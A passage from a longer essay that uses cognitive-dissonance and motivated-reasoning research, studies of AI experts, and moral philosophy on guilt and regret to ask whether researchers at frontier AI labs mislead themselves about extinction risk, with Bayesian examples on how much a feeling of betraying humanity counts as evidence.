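In his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with each other or with their behaviour, and that they try to reduce this discomfort. They can do so by changing their behaviour, but changing a belief is often easier.

In 1959 Festinger and a colleague had students spend an hour on a dull task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that it was fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students paid $20 later rated the task −0.05 on average, and those paid $1 rated it +1.35. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while the students paid $1 had to persuade themselves that it wasn't much of a lie.

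Later evidence for the theory has been mixed. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues ran a related experiment in 39 laboratories, in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Their opinions shifted towards what they had written, but they shifted about as much when the students had little choice about writing it, which the theory doesn't predict.

George Akerlof and William Dickens turned the idea into an economic model in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). Workers take a dangerous job for the higher wages, as FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) summarises it, and adjust their beliefs afterwards. The model treats the belief as a choice. Thinking that the job is safe brings relief from fear, but it also leads to mistakes later, when protective equipment comes on the market and the worker doesn't buy it. The worker picks the comforting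 belief if

relief from fear > expected cost of the mistakes

Suppose a machine gives a factory worker a 1% chance each year of an injury that she would pay $100,000 to avoid. Next year she will be able to buy a $500 guard that removes the danger. The guard would save her $1,000 on average, so without it she would be $500 worse off on average. She is better off facing the truth if a year without worry is worth $400 to her, but better off believing that the machine is safe if it is worth $600.

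An AI researcher's position is different. In the replaceability example, one researcher's job raised the chance of extinction by one in a million. If she values her own life at $10 million, mistakenly staying in the job has an expected cost to her of $10.

| | Factory worker | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from believing the work is safe | $400 | $400 |
| Expected cost of the mistake to herself | $500 | $10 |
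| Expected deaths among other people | none | 8,000 |
| Belief that suits her better | the true one | the comforting one |

Even if she counts a partner and three children as equal to herself, the mistake costs only $50. Everyone shares the danger, and her decision hardly changes her own risk, so she has almost no selfish reason to correct a pleasant error. The model gives reason to doubt the common argument that AI researchers must have thought the danger through because they would die too.

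But the table assumes that she is entirely selfish. If she gives a stranger's life even one two-hundred-millionth of the weight of her own, the 8,000 deaths outweigh her relief and she should face the truth. Nearly everyone cares about strangers more than that. A one-in-a-million chance doesn't feel like 8,000 deaths, so she may never do the calculation. If she does, and still wants to feel better, she will have to believe something that removes those deaths from the calculation, such as that a replacement would do the same harm or that her work makes AI safer.

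*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes how people can form such beliefs without consciously choosing them. People avoid sources that might hold bad news, as many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free and accurate test. They explain away the warnings they do receive. They also take their own actions as evidence about themselves, so a researcher who turned down a better-paid job to work on safety may treat that sacrifice as proof that the work is good.

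Intelligence doesn't protect people from motivated reasoning and may make it worse, since a clever person can build a better excuse. In the studies that Bénabou and Tirole review, people who scored highest on tests of careful reasoning were less biased than others on neutral questions but more biased on politically charged ones. The two economists add that people in a group can reinforce one another's illusions. If all your colleagues will carry on whatever you think, facing the danger brings you dread and very little power to reduce it.

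### Experiments on self-serving belief

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) how quickly an interest can distort a judgement. They gave pairs of people the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what the judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement.

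When participants knew their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged $18,555 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was $6,936 and 6% failed to settle. Everyone read the same file and had the same reward for being right.

Other people avoid finding out whether they are doing harm. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let participants choose between $5 each for themselves and a stranger, and $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger. 74% chose the equal split. In another version, they didn't know whether taking the $6 would hurt the stranger, but could find out by clicking a button, at no cost. 44% didn't click. When taking the $6 really would hurt the stranger, only 38% chose the equal split. Coxon did something a little like this at OpenAI, where he says he treated the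 work as mathematics and left strategy to others.

The experiment closest to the situation at the AI companies is *Conveniently Upset* (2015) by Rafael Di Tella and colleagues. Two strangers earned tokens, and one of them, the allocator, could take some of the other's. Some allocators could take up to eight tokens and others only two. The other player could cheat the allocator by accepting a secret side payment to sell everybody's tokens at a low price. Allocators who could take more tokens took more, and they were also more likely to believe that the other player had cheated them, although being able to take more was no evidence of it. It seems they thought worse of the stranger because this made taking the tokens easier to justify.

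These are all small decisions by people who would never meet again, and they don't show how large such a bias would be in someone who has thought about AI risk for ten years. It could be smaller, because that person has had time to notice it, or larger, because they have a career at stake instead of a few dollars.

### Studies of people who work on AI

There is little direct evidence of what Bengio describes. In the pilot studies reported in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025), people working on AI systems wrote down their thoughts about those systems. One participant wrote of "a great desire to prove that AI, this AI, is useful", and said that this expectation was sometimes very heavy and "prevents one from thinking about risks or alternatives". This matches Bengio's description almost exactly, but it is a single note from one participant.

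*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and engineers 3.57. The engineers' answer fits motivated reasoning, since they build the systems. But academics, who have much less money at stake, gave nearly the same answer, and safety researchers have an interest in the danger being real. People also choose their field partly because of what they already believe. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so few of them can have been in complete denial.

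An older survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that machine-learning researchers were aware that their work might do harm. Most wanted researchers to review possible harms before publishing. But respondents were less eminent on average than non-respondents, so the survey may have missed researchers like Bengio, who had the most to lose by agreeing.

### When people who stay admit the danger

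Denial can't explain Hubinger or the lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, since they state the danger publicly. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, may have been slow to question the pace of development, but he did so while still in the job. Slashdot reported that, hours before Coxon resigned, Clark wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast.

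Marks says that senior staff at the AI labs are generally the most worried. In organisations in denial, managers tend to be less worried than the staff below them. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

People outside the companies are worried too. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. If lab employees were hiding the danger from themselves, their estimates should be clearly lower, but those who speak publicly give similar figures.

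Factory workers don't seem to deny danger much either. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which only 24% of those in the safest industries called their jobs dangerous, and the share rose with the actual injury rate. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites earlier evidence of the same pattern, and of higher pay for workers who saw the risks. This evidence counts against a crude version of Akerlof and Dickens's theory but fits the more careful version, because a worker who ignores a dangerous machine may lose a hand.

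A researcher who admits the danger can still be biased about her other reasons for staying. In the replaceability example, if a replacement would have done half of her work, she adds 4,000 expected deaths. If she persuades herself that the figure is 99.9%, her estimate falls to eight. To reach eight by denying the danger instead, she would have to cut her estimate of the risk from 10% to 0.02%. Her colleagues would notice that, but nobody can check what her replacement would have done. Wishful thinking is therefore probably strongest in the beliefs that are hardest to test, such as how inevitable superintelligence is, how reckless the rivals are and how useful one's own work is.

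Zarkesh's letter describes this from the inside. Like Jeff Wu, Zarkesh argues that the race argument gives Anthropic a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially Sam Altman, since "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Di Tella's allocators had the same reason to think badly of others when they divided their tokens. Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing ahead as desirable. By Zarkesh's account, a low opinion of its rivals made each step easier to defend.

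Zarkesh also thinks that altruism made the bias worse, because people who have built their identity on doing good find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work does harm. This fits the experiment with the $1 and $20 lies. *Crime and Punishment Again* (Dickens, 1986) describes a similar experiment, in which adults forbade children to play with a very attractive toy, threatening some with mild punishment and others with severe punishment. Weeks later, when there was no longer a threat, the severely threatened children were more likely to play with the toy. The mildly threatened children had apparently needed a reason for obeying, and had decided that the toy wasn't much good.

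Dickens then used this idea to build a model in which harsher punishment can increase crime. In his example, the crime rate rises from 4% to 35% when the penalty increases by about half, because people who obey out of fear no longer need to convince themselves that crime isn't worthwhile.

High pay may have a similar effect at the labs. A financial adviser to newly rich technology workers told Axios, in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), that even people with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their luck changed. People who stay for the money can admit that the work is dangerous and still have a reason to do it, but people who took the job to protect humanity need to believe that it does. If this is right, the most idealistic employees may be the least reliable judges of whether their company does good, even though their motives are better. This is a guess based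 on experiments with dull tasks and toys, but Zarkesh's experience supports it.

The rivals may still be untrustworthy. A belief can be both convenient and true, and Altman has given people reasons to distrust him that don't depend on anyone's need for comfort. Motivated reasoning is a reason to ask how a belief would look to someone with no stake in it. If Anthropic's staff consider OpenAI much more reckless than informed outsiders do, and OpenAI's staff do the same with Anthropic, at least one group is fooling itself.

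### Reasons to be too alarmed, or too keen to leave

People who warn about AI have interests as well. Lambert (2026) observes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that "fear sells", and that the most extreme views, such as moderate chances of mass extinction, were the ones that reached the public. Researchers who sound calm in interviews get fewer invitations to give them, and nonprofits that study extinction need donors who fear it. It is also flattering to believe that one's work could decide the fate of the species, and that vanity could make researchers both overestimate the danger and be reluctant to leave.

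After Coxon's resignation, a wave of posts on X claimed that wealthy interests had paid for the warnings. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) replies that industry insiders and political groups who oppose regulation were promoting that claim, but concedes that many well-funded groups do spread the warnings and deserve scepticism. Knowing who funds an argument is useful, but both sides have funders here, so the arguments themselves still need to be examined.

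People who leave also want to believe they were right to. In a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm, women rated household appliances, chose one of two to keep and then rated them all again. The second time, they liked the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Someone who has given up a successful career and perhaps a fortune would find it painful to conclude that staying would have done more good. Coxon, Zarkesh and Bengio all have this reason to think badly of the labs.

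Zarkesh says the full extent of the earlier bias became clear only after three months of talking to hundreds of people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. This may be what escaping a bias feels like, but joining a new group with different biases would probably feel much the same. In the letter, Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit, including for delaying its next large training run. That counts in Zarkesh's favour, because someone who only wanted to feel better about quitting would have left it out.

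In a follow-up to the lawsuit experiment, Babcock and Loewenstein told some participants about self-serving bias before the bargaining. These participants expected their opponents to be biased, but their own guesses didn't change. The researchers asked other participants to write down the weaknesses of their own side's case. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,674, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. A lab employee who reads Bengio's confession may therefore only think of colleagues it applies to. Writing out the best case for resigning would probably help more, and people who have resigned could write out the best case for having stayed.

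## Is a feeling of betraying humanity evidence of wrongdoing?

A researcher who has learned to distrust her arguments for staying at a frontier lab may wonder whether to trust her feelings instead. If she feels that she is betraying humanity, does that show her work is wrong?

A feeling of betraying humanity is some evidence of wrongdoing, but usually not much. It counts as evidence only if people have it more often when their work is wrong than when it is right, and nobody has measured this among AI researchers. The feeling is more useful as a reason to find out what is causing it. Margalit's doubt that anyone can betray a whole species matters little here, because a person can feel like a traitor without being one and can wrong humanity without betraying it.

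### What the feeling might show

The work may be wrong. Rotblat was unhappy at Los Alamos for months before he had proof that Germany was not building a bomb, and his unease turned out to be reasonably well founded.

The work may also be the right choice and still have something morally bad about it. Joe Carlsmith thinks that joining Anthropic might be the best way he can help, and also that no company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. If he is right about both, he has chosen well but still has something to feel bad about, because other people bear a risk they never agreed to.

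The feeling may also be evidence only about the person who has it. Anxious people can feel guilty about unanswered e-mails. Others feel guilty because the people around them disapprove. A researcher who was content with her work may feel like a traitor two days later because a colleague's resignation is in the news, although her own work hasn't changed.

### Emotions as perceptions

The philosopher Christine Tappolet thinks that emotions are perceptions of value. When we fear something, we perceive it as dangerous, much as we see a banana as yellow. Like sight, emotions come without our choosing them and can be right or wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion, they also give us reason to believe things, unless we learn something to the contrary. On this view, a researcher who feels that she is wronging people has some reason to believe that she is, even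 before she has worked out an argument.

An emotion can persist even when we judge it to be mistaken, just as a straight pencil in a glass of water still looks bent when we know it is straight. For example, a visitor on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon may be terrified although she is sure that it will hold her. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson discuss such cases in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion*, first published in 2003. They call an emotion recalcitrant if it exists "despite the agent's making a judgment that is in tension with it", as quoted in iCog's *The cognitive impenetrability of recalcitrant emotions*. One of iCog's examples is being angry with a colleague over a remark that you know wasn't offensive. D'Arms and Jacobson explain such conflicts by proposing that we evaluate things in two separate ways, one emotional and one verbal, which can disagree.

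Bennett Helm objects that there is something irrational about fearing a platform you believe is safe, but nothing irrational about seeing a straight pencil as bent. He thinks that because fear pushes you to act, part of you has accepted that the platform is dangerous. Sabine Döring, who also treats emotions as something like perceptions, agrees that the emotion and the judgement are in rational conflict, as Laasik explains in *Recalcitrant Emotions*, but she denies that they contradict each other. The frightened visitor doesn't believe both that the platform will hold and that it won't.

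A researcher who has concluded that her work is right but still feels like a traitor resembles the visitor. Her judgement may be at fault, even though the word "recalcitrant" implies that the emotion must be. The visitor can overrule her fear because engineers have tested the platform and thousands of people have walked on it. The researcher is much less justified in overruling her feeling, because her judgement rests on guesses about how reckless her company's rivals are and who would replace her.

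### Emotions as a reason to look

Michael Brady rejects the comparison between emotion and perception. In his account, which Monteleone reviews in *Emotional Insight*, an emotion begins with a quick, rough appraisal and then holds our attention, so that we keep looking for evidence that the appraisal was correct. Someone who is afraid of a lion notices the claws and teeth that make it dangerous. Once she has noticed them, her fear gives her no further reason to believe the lion is dangerous. Until then, Brady thinks, her fear can serve as one of the "useful stand-ins or surrogates for genuine reasons".

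A researcher who feels guilty should try to find out why. If she discovers that her company has begun to skip safety tests, the skipped tests are a reason to leave, and her guilt doesn't make that reason any stronger. If she looks hard and finds nothing wrong, the feeling should count for little as evidence. It may still count for something, because people sometimes notice that something is wrong before they can explain it, as when they distrust a salesman without knowing why.

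Brady's account fits this case better than Tappolet's, because whether it is wrong to help build superintelligence depends on probabilities, what rivals would do and who would replace the researcher, and nobody can perceive these the way they can see a lion. In practice, the two theories have similar implications at first, since under both a feeling can count provisionally as evidence. They differ on whether it still counts after the researcher has weighed the reasons.

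Monteleone doubts, however, that emotions make people search honestly for reasons. When someone honks at a dangerous driver, the driver often gets angry and finds reasons to blame the other person, because this protects his self-esteem. Guilt could have a similar effect. A guilty researcher has a motive to find her rivals reckless if she wants to stay, or her employer reckless if she wants to leave.

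### Guilt after the right choice

Guilt or regret can remain even when someone has made the best choice available. Bernard Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" that when one of two conflicting duties outweighs the other, the outweighed duty still applies, and our regret about failing it reflects that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* gives the example of an officer of a wrecked ship who beats drowning people away from an overcrowded lifeboat with an oar. He saves as many people as anyone could have, but the memory torments him. It would be grotesque to tell him that he did what morality required and so shouldn't give it a second thought.

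Ruth Barcan Marcus took a similar view. Suppose you feel you should give your money both to a homeless person in front of you and to a charity that would help fifteen others, but you can't afford both. 3:16 AM's *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality (7)* explains that, in her view, if you choose one and regret not doing the other, your regret shows that the other was a real duty too. Marcus even says that a person in such a conflict is guilty whatever they do. Patricia Greenspan finds this implausible for a doctor who can save only one of two patients in equal need.

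Critics also distinguish guilt from regret. Guilt includes the belief that one did wrong, and regret doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. She will feel intense regret at the pain she causes, but she needn't believe that she did anything wrong. Since both feelings can range from mild to overwhelming, the strength of a feeling doesn't show which one it is. Critics object, too, that anyone who argues that a person must have done wrong because guilt is the appropriate response has assumed the conclusion.

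If the researcher feels guilt in this strict sense, her feeling already includes the belief that she is doing wrong, so it can't also be independent evidence for that belief. The raw unease she feels before deciding what to call it might be evidence.

Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, points out that we may owe people an explanation, an apology or compensation without having wronged them. Fives (2024) thinks that Williams still has to explain why we should feel any regret about a reason that was outweighed. A doctoral dissertation, *How Should One Feel?* (2002), argues that a truly admirable person would not feel guilt after a moral dilemma. That is hard to accept in the officer's case, because most of us would be afraid of an officer who was untroubled afterwards.

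Even if the critics are right about guilt, regret after a good decision makes sense. Williams described the central thought in regret as something like "how much better if it had been otherwise", as quoted in *The 'constitutive thought' of regret*. Carlsmith could think this about the race to build superintelligence and still be right to work at Anthropic.

But the comparison with a lifeboat officer flatters people at AI companies. The officer didn't cause the wreck, didn't profit from keeping people out, and had only minutes to act, whereas a researcher has years to think and can resign at any time.

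Marcus thought that we should also arrange our lives so that such conflicts don't arise. A researcher who regards her job as a regrettable necessity should therefore try to make it unnecessary, for example by supporting capability restraint. If she feels terrible about the race but opposes every proposal to slow it down, her regret is hard to take seriously.

The feeling may also be about an earlier decision. Someone who knowingly makes two conflicting promises will have to break one, and even if they break the right one, they were wrong to make both. Similarly, a founder who helped start the race to build superintelligence might now do more harm by leaving than by staying, but could still deserve to feel guilty for helping to start it. An engineer who joined last year is less responsible for that.

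### Feelings about very large and unfamiliar risks

There is a good case for distrusting moral feelings about superintelligence in particular. Many psychologists think moral emotions work like the automatic settings on a camera, and deliberate reasoning like the manual mode we need when those settings fail. The automatic responses probably evolved because they helped people live in groups. Ronald de Sousa adds that we learn our emotions from typical scenes in childhood, and later from stories, and then apply them to new situations whether or not they fit.

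We learn what betrayal feels like from acts such as telling a friend's secret, and none of these involves a one-in-a-million contribution to the death of everyone on Earth. The feeling also doesn't grow in proportion to the harm. Nobody feels a thousand times worse about 8 million expected deaths than about 8,000, and a person may feel worse about forgetting her mother's birthday than about either.

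These automatic feelings also tend to arise whenever we break a rule that normally holds, even if we have an excellent reason. "Don't endanger people who haven't agreed to it" is such a rule. Every lab employee who believes in a 10% risk is breaking it, so one might expect all of them to feel uneasy, including those with good reasons. The feeling would then be good evidence that an action has a moral downside, but poor evidence of whether that downside is justified.

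Calm is no more reliable than guilt. Someone who feels fine about a 10% chance of extinction is also relying on emotions that developed for much smaller problems. If our feelings usually respond too weakly to huge numbers, we should worry more about feeling too little guilt than too much.

Deliberate reasoning is also unproven here, because nobody has checked a calculation about human extinction against the outcome. The result can depend almost entirely on a guess about whether someone else would do the work if the researcher quit. A feeling is a poor way to check a calculation, but it can alert researchers to a conclusion they may have accepted because it was comfortable.

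Part of the question is familiar, because people have always had to decide whether they may endanger others without asking, profit from doing so, or keep quiet about it. Moral feelings about such questions therefore draw on long experience. So the researcher should ignore her feelings about how likely a catastrophe is, since they are almost no evidence of its likelihood, but take more seriously her feelings about how she is treating the people who might die in one.

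### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a feeling should change someone's mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that her work is wrong before she considers how she feels. Suppose also that the feeling of betraying humanity arises in 60% of cases where the work is wrong and in 30% of cases where it is right.

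Imagine 100 researchers in her position. Of the 30 whose work is wrong, 18 have the feeling. Of the 70 whose work is right, 21 have it. So 39 people have the feeling and 18 of them are doing something wrong, which is 46%. As a formula,

P(wrong | feeling) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.46

Of the 61 people without the feeling, 12 are doing something wrong. The feeling therefore raises the probability of wrongdoing from 30% to 46%, and its absence lowers it to about 20%.

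Although the feeling is twice as common when the work is wrong, the researcher's work is still slightly more likely to be right, with a 46% chance of being wrong. But that chance is very high for something this serious, and she would be foolish to carry on without looking into it.

If the feeling is equally common among researchers who are doing wrong and those who aren't, having it shouldn't change a researcher's estimate that she is doing wrong. Suppose she starts at 30%, as if 30 of 100 researchers in her position were doing wrong. If 60% of each group have the feeling, that is 18 of the 30 who are doing wrong and 42 of the 70 who aren't. Of the 60 who have it, 18 are doing wrong, which is still 30%. This is true even if the feeling is overwhelming.

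The calculation so far treats everyone whose work is right the same. Suppose that half of those 70 researchers do work with a real moral downside and 40% of them have the feeling, while the other half do work with no such downside and only 20% have it. The total number with the feeling is still 21.

| | Before considering the feeling | If she has it | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work is wrong | 30% | 46% | 20% |
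| The work is right but has a real moral cost | 35% | 36% | 34% |
| The work is right and has no such cost | 35% | 18% | 46% |

The feeling leaves it open whether her work is wrong, but it halves the chance that she has nothing to answer for, to 18%.

She could easily count the same evidence twice. If she wakes up with the feeling five mornings in a row and doubles the odds each time, her estimate will rise from 30% to 93%. But the five mornings aren't independent, so she learns very little after the first. She would also be counting twice if she felt guilty only because she had read that the risk was 10%, and had already used that figure to arrive at her 30%.

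### What makes the feeling more or less reliable

How much the feeling counts as evidence depends on how often each group has it, which varies with temperament and surroundings. Each row of the table starts from the same 30%.

| Who has the feeling | If the work is wrong | If the work is right | Chance of wrong, with the feeling | Chance of wrong, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher in the example | 60% | 30% | 46% | 20% |
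| Someone who feels guilty about nearly everything | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Someone whose pay and colleagues dull all guilt by half | 30% | 15% | 46% | 26% |
| Someone whose pay and colleagues dull only deserved guilt | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A very anxious person's feeling of betraying humanity is almost no evidence of wrongdoing, because she would probably feel it anyway, but its absence would be informative. If high pay and friendly colleagues dull everyone's guilt equally, feeling fine is little evidence that a person is doing nothing wrong, though feeling guilty is still as much reason for concern as before. Robert Wilson didn't consider leaving Los Alamos, but his colleagues weren't considering it either, so this was poor evidence that he was right to stay.

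The last row of the table is the most worrying because people whose work is wrong have more guilt to escape, so they may try harder to escape it. If motivated reasoning removes enough of their guilt, the feeling stops being evidence of wrongdoing. It could even be evidence against wrongdoing, if conscientious people both choose better jobs and worry more about them.

Resignations can also make colleagues' calm misleading. Suppose that two-thirds of the 39 researchers with the feeling resign, at the same rate whether or not their work is wrong. That leaves 13 uneasy people among 74. A newcomer who asks around will find that fewer than one in five of her colleagues has the feeling, compared with nearly two in five before. Nobody's work has become more acceptable, so their calm shouldn't reassure her much. If she has the feeling herself, it is as strong a sign of wrongdoing as it was before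 the resignations, because 6 of the 13 who stayed are doing something wrong, the same 46% as before.

Researchers who resign may feel like traitors too, since someone who leaves a close team during a difficult project will probably feel that they have let their friends down. They are likely to feel this guilt whether or not it was right to leave, so it is hardly evidence against leaving. It may also be much stronger than any guilt about humanity, because they know their colleagues and have never met most of the people who might die.

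Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who wanted to join the Free French forces but was his mother's only consolation. He would probably have felt guilty whether he went or stayed. A researcher who expects to feel guilty whether she stays or leaves can't decide by asking which guilt would be worse, because the worse guilt may just concern the colleagues she sees every day.

### Checks a researcher could make

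A researcher who feels she is betraying humanity could begin by asking what fact would remove the feeling. If Rotblat had learned in 1944 that Germany was a month away from a bomb, he would presumably have felt better about his work. She might feel better about hers if she had good evidence that her replacement would be more reckless, or that her team had stopped the release of a dangerous model. Once she can name such a fact, she knows roughly what is bothering her and may be able to check whether the fact is true.

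If only her friends' approval would ease a researcher's feeling of betrayal, she has probably absorbed their disapproval. If nothing would ease it, she may be anxious, but she may also object on principle to taking risks with other people's lives. One way to tell is to imagine that everyone on Earth had understood the risk and agreed to it. That should remove an objection about consent but probably not general anxiety.

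She could also imagine a stranger who does the same job at a rival company for the same salary and gives the same explanation. If she would condemn the stranger, she needs to find a real difference between them, but she may be judging herself too harshly if she would readily forgive the stranger.

Time away from the office might also help, as it did for Shaya Zarkesh after leaving Anthropic. If a researcher's unease grows while she is away, her colleagues may have been dulling it, and if it fades after two weeks without social media, other people's alarm may have been adding to it. Neither result would prove much, since most things feel better on holiday, so she could also write down what she thinks before she goes and again some weeks after she returns.

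The hardest check for a researcher is to imagine justifying her work to someone it endangers, such as a bus driver with two small children. She could at least tell him, "I think somebody worse would build it, and this is what I have done to make it safer," and he could ask how she knows. She could not offer him "Somebody was going to get rich from this" as a justification. If she would leave out her shares in the company, or give him a lower estimate of the risk than she gives her colleagues, she has a specific reason to be uneasy.

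It isn't enough for a researcher to be able to say it, because a fluent speaker can make almost anything sound reasonable, and the driver may still say no. Hugo de Garis put the question to his audiences, and about half of them said no, but he kept building. A researcher who tries this check should decide beforehand what she will do if the answer is no.
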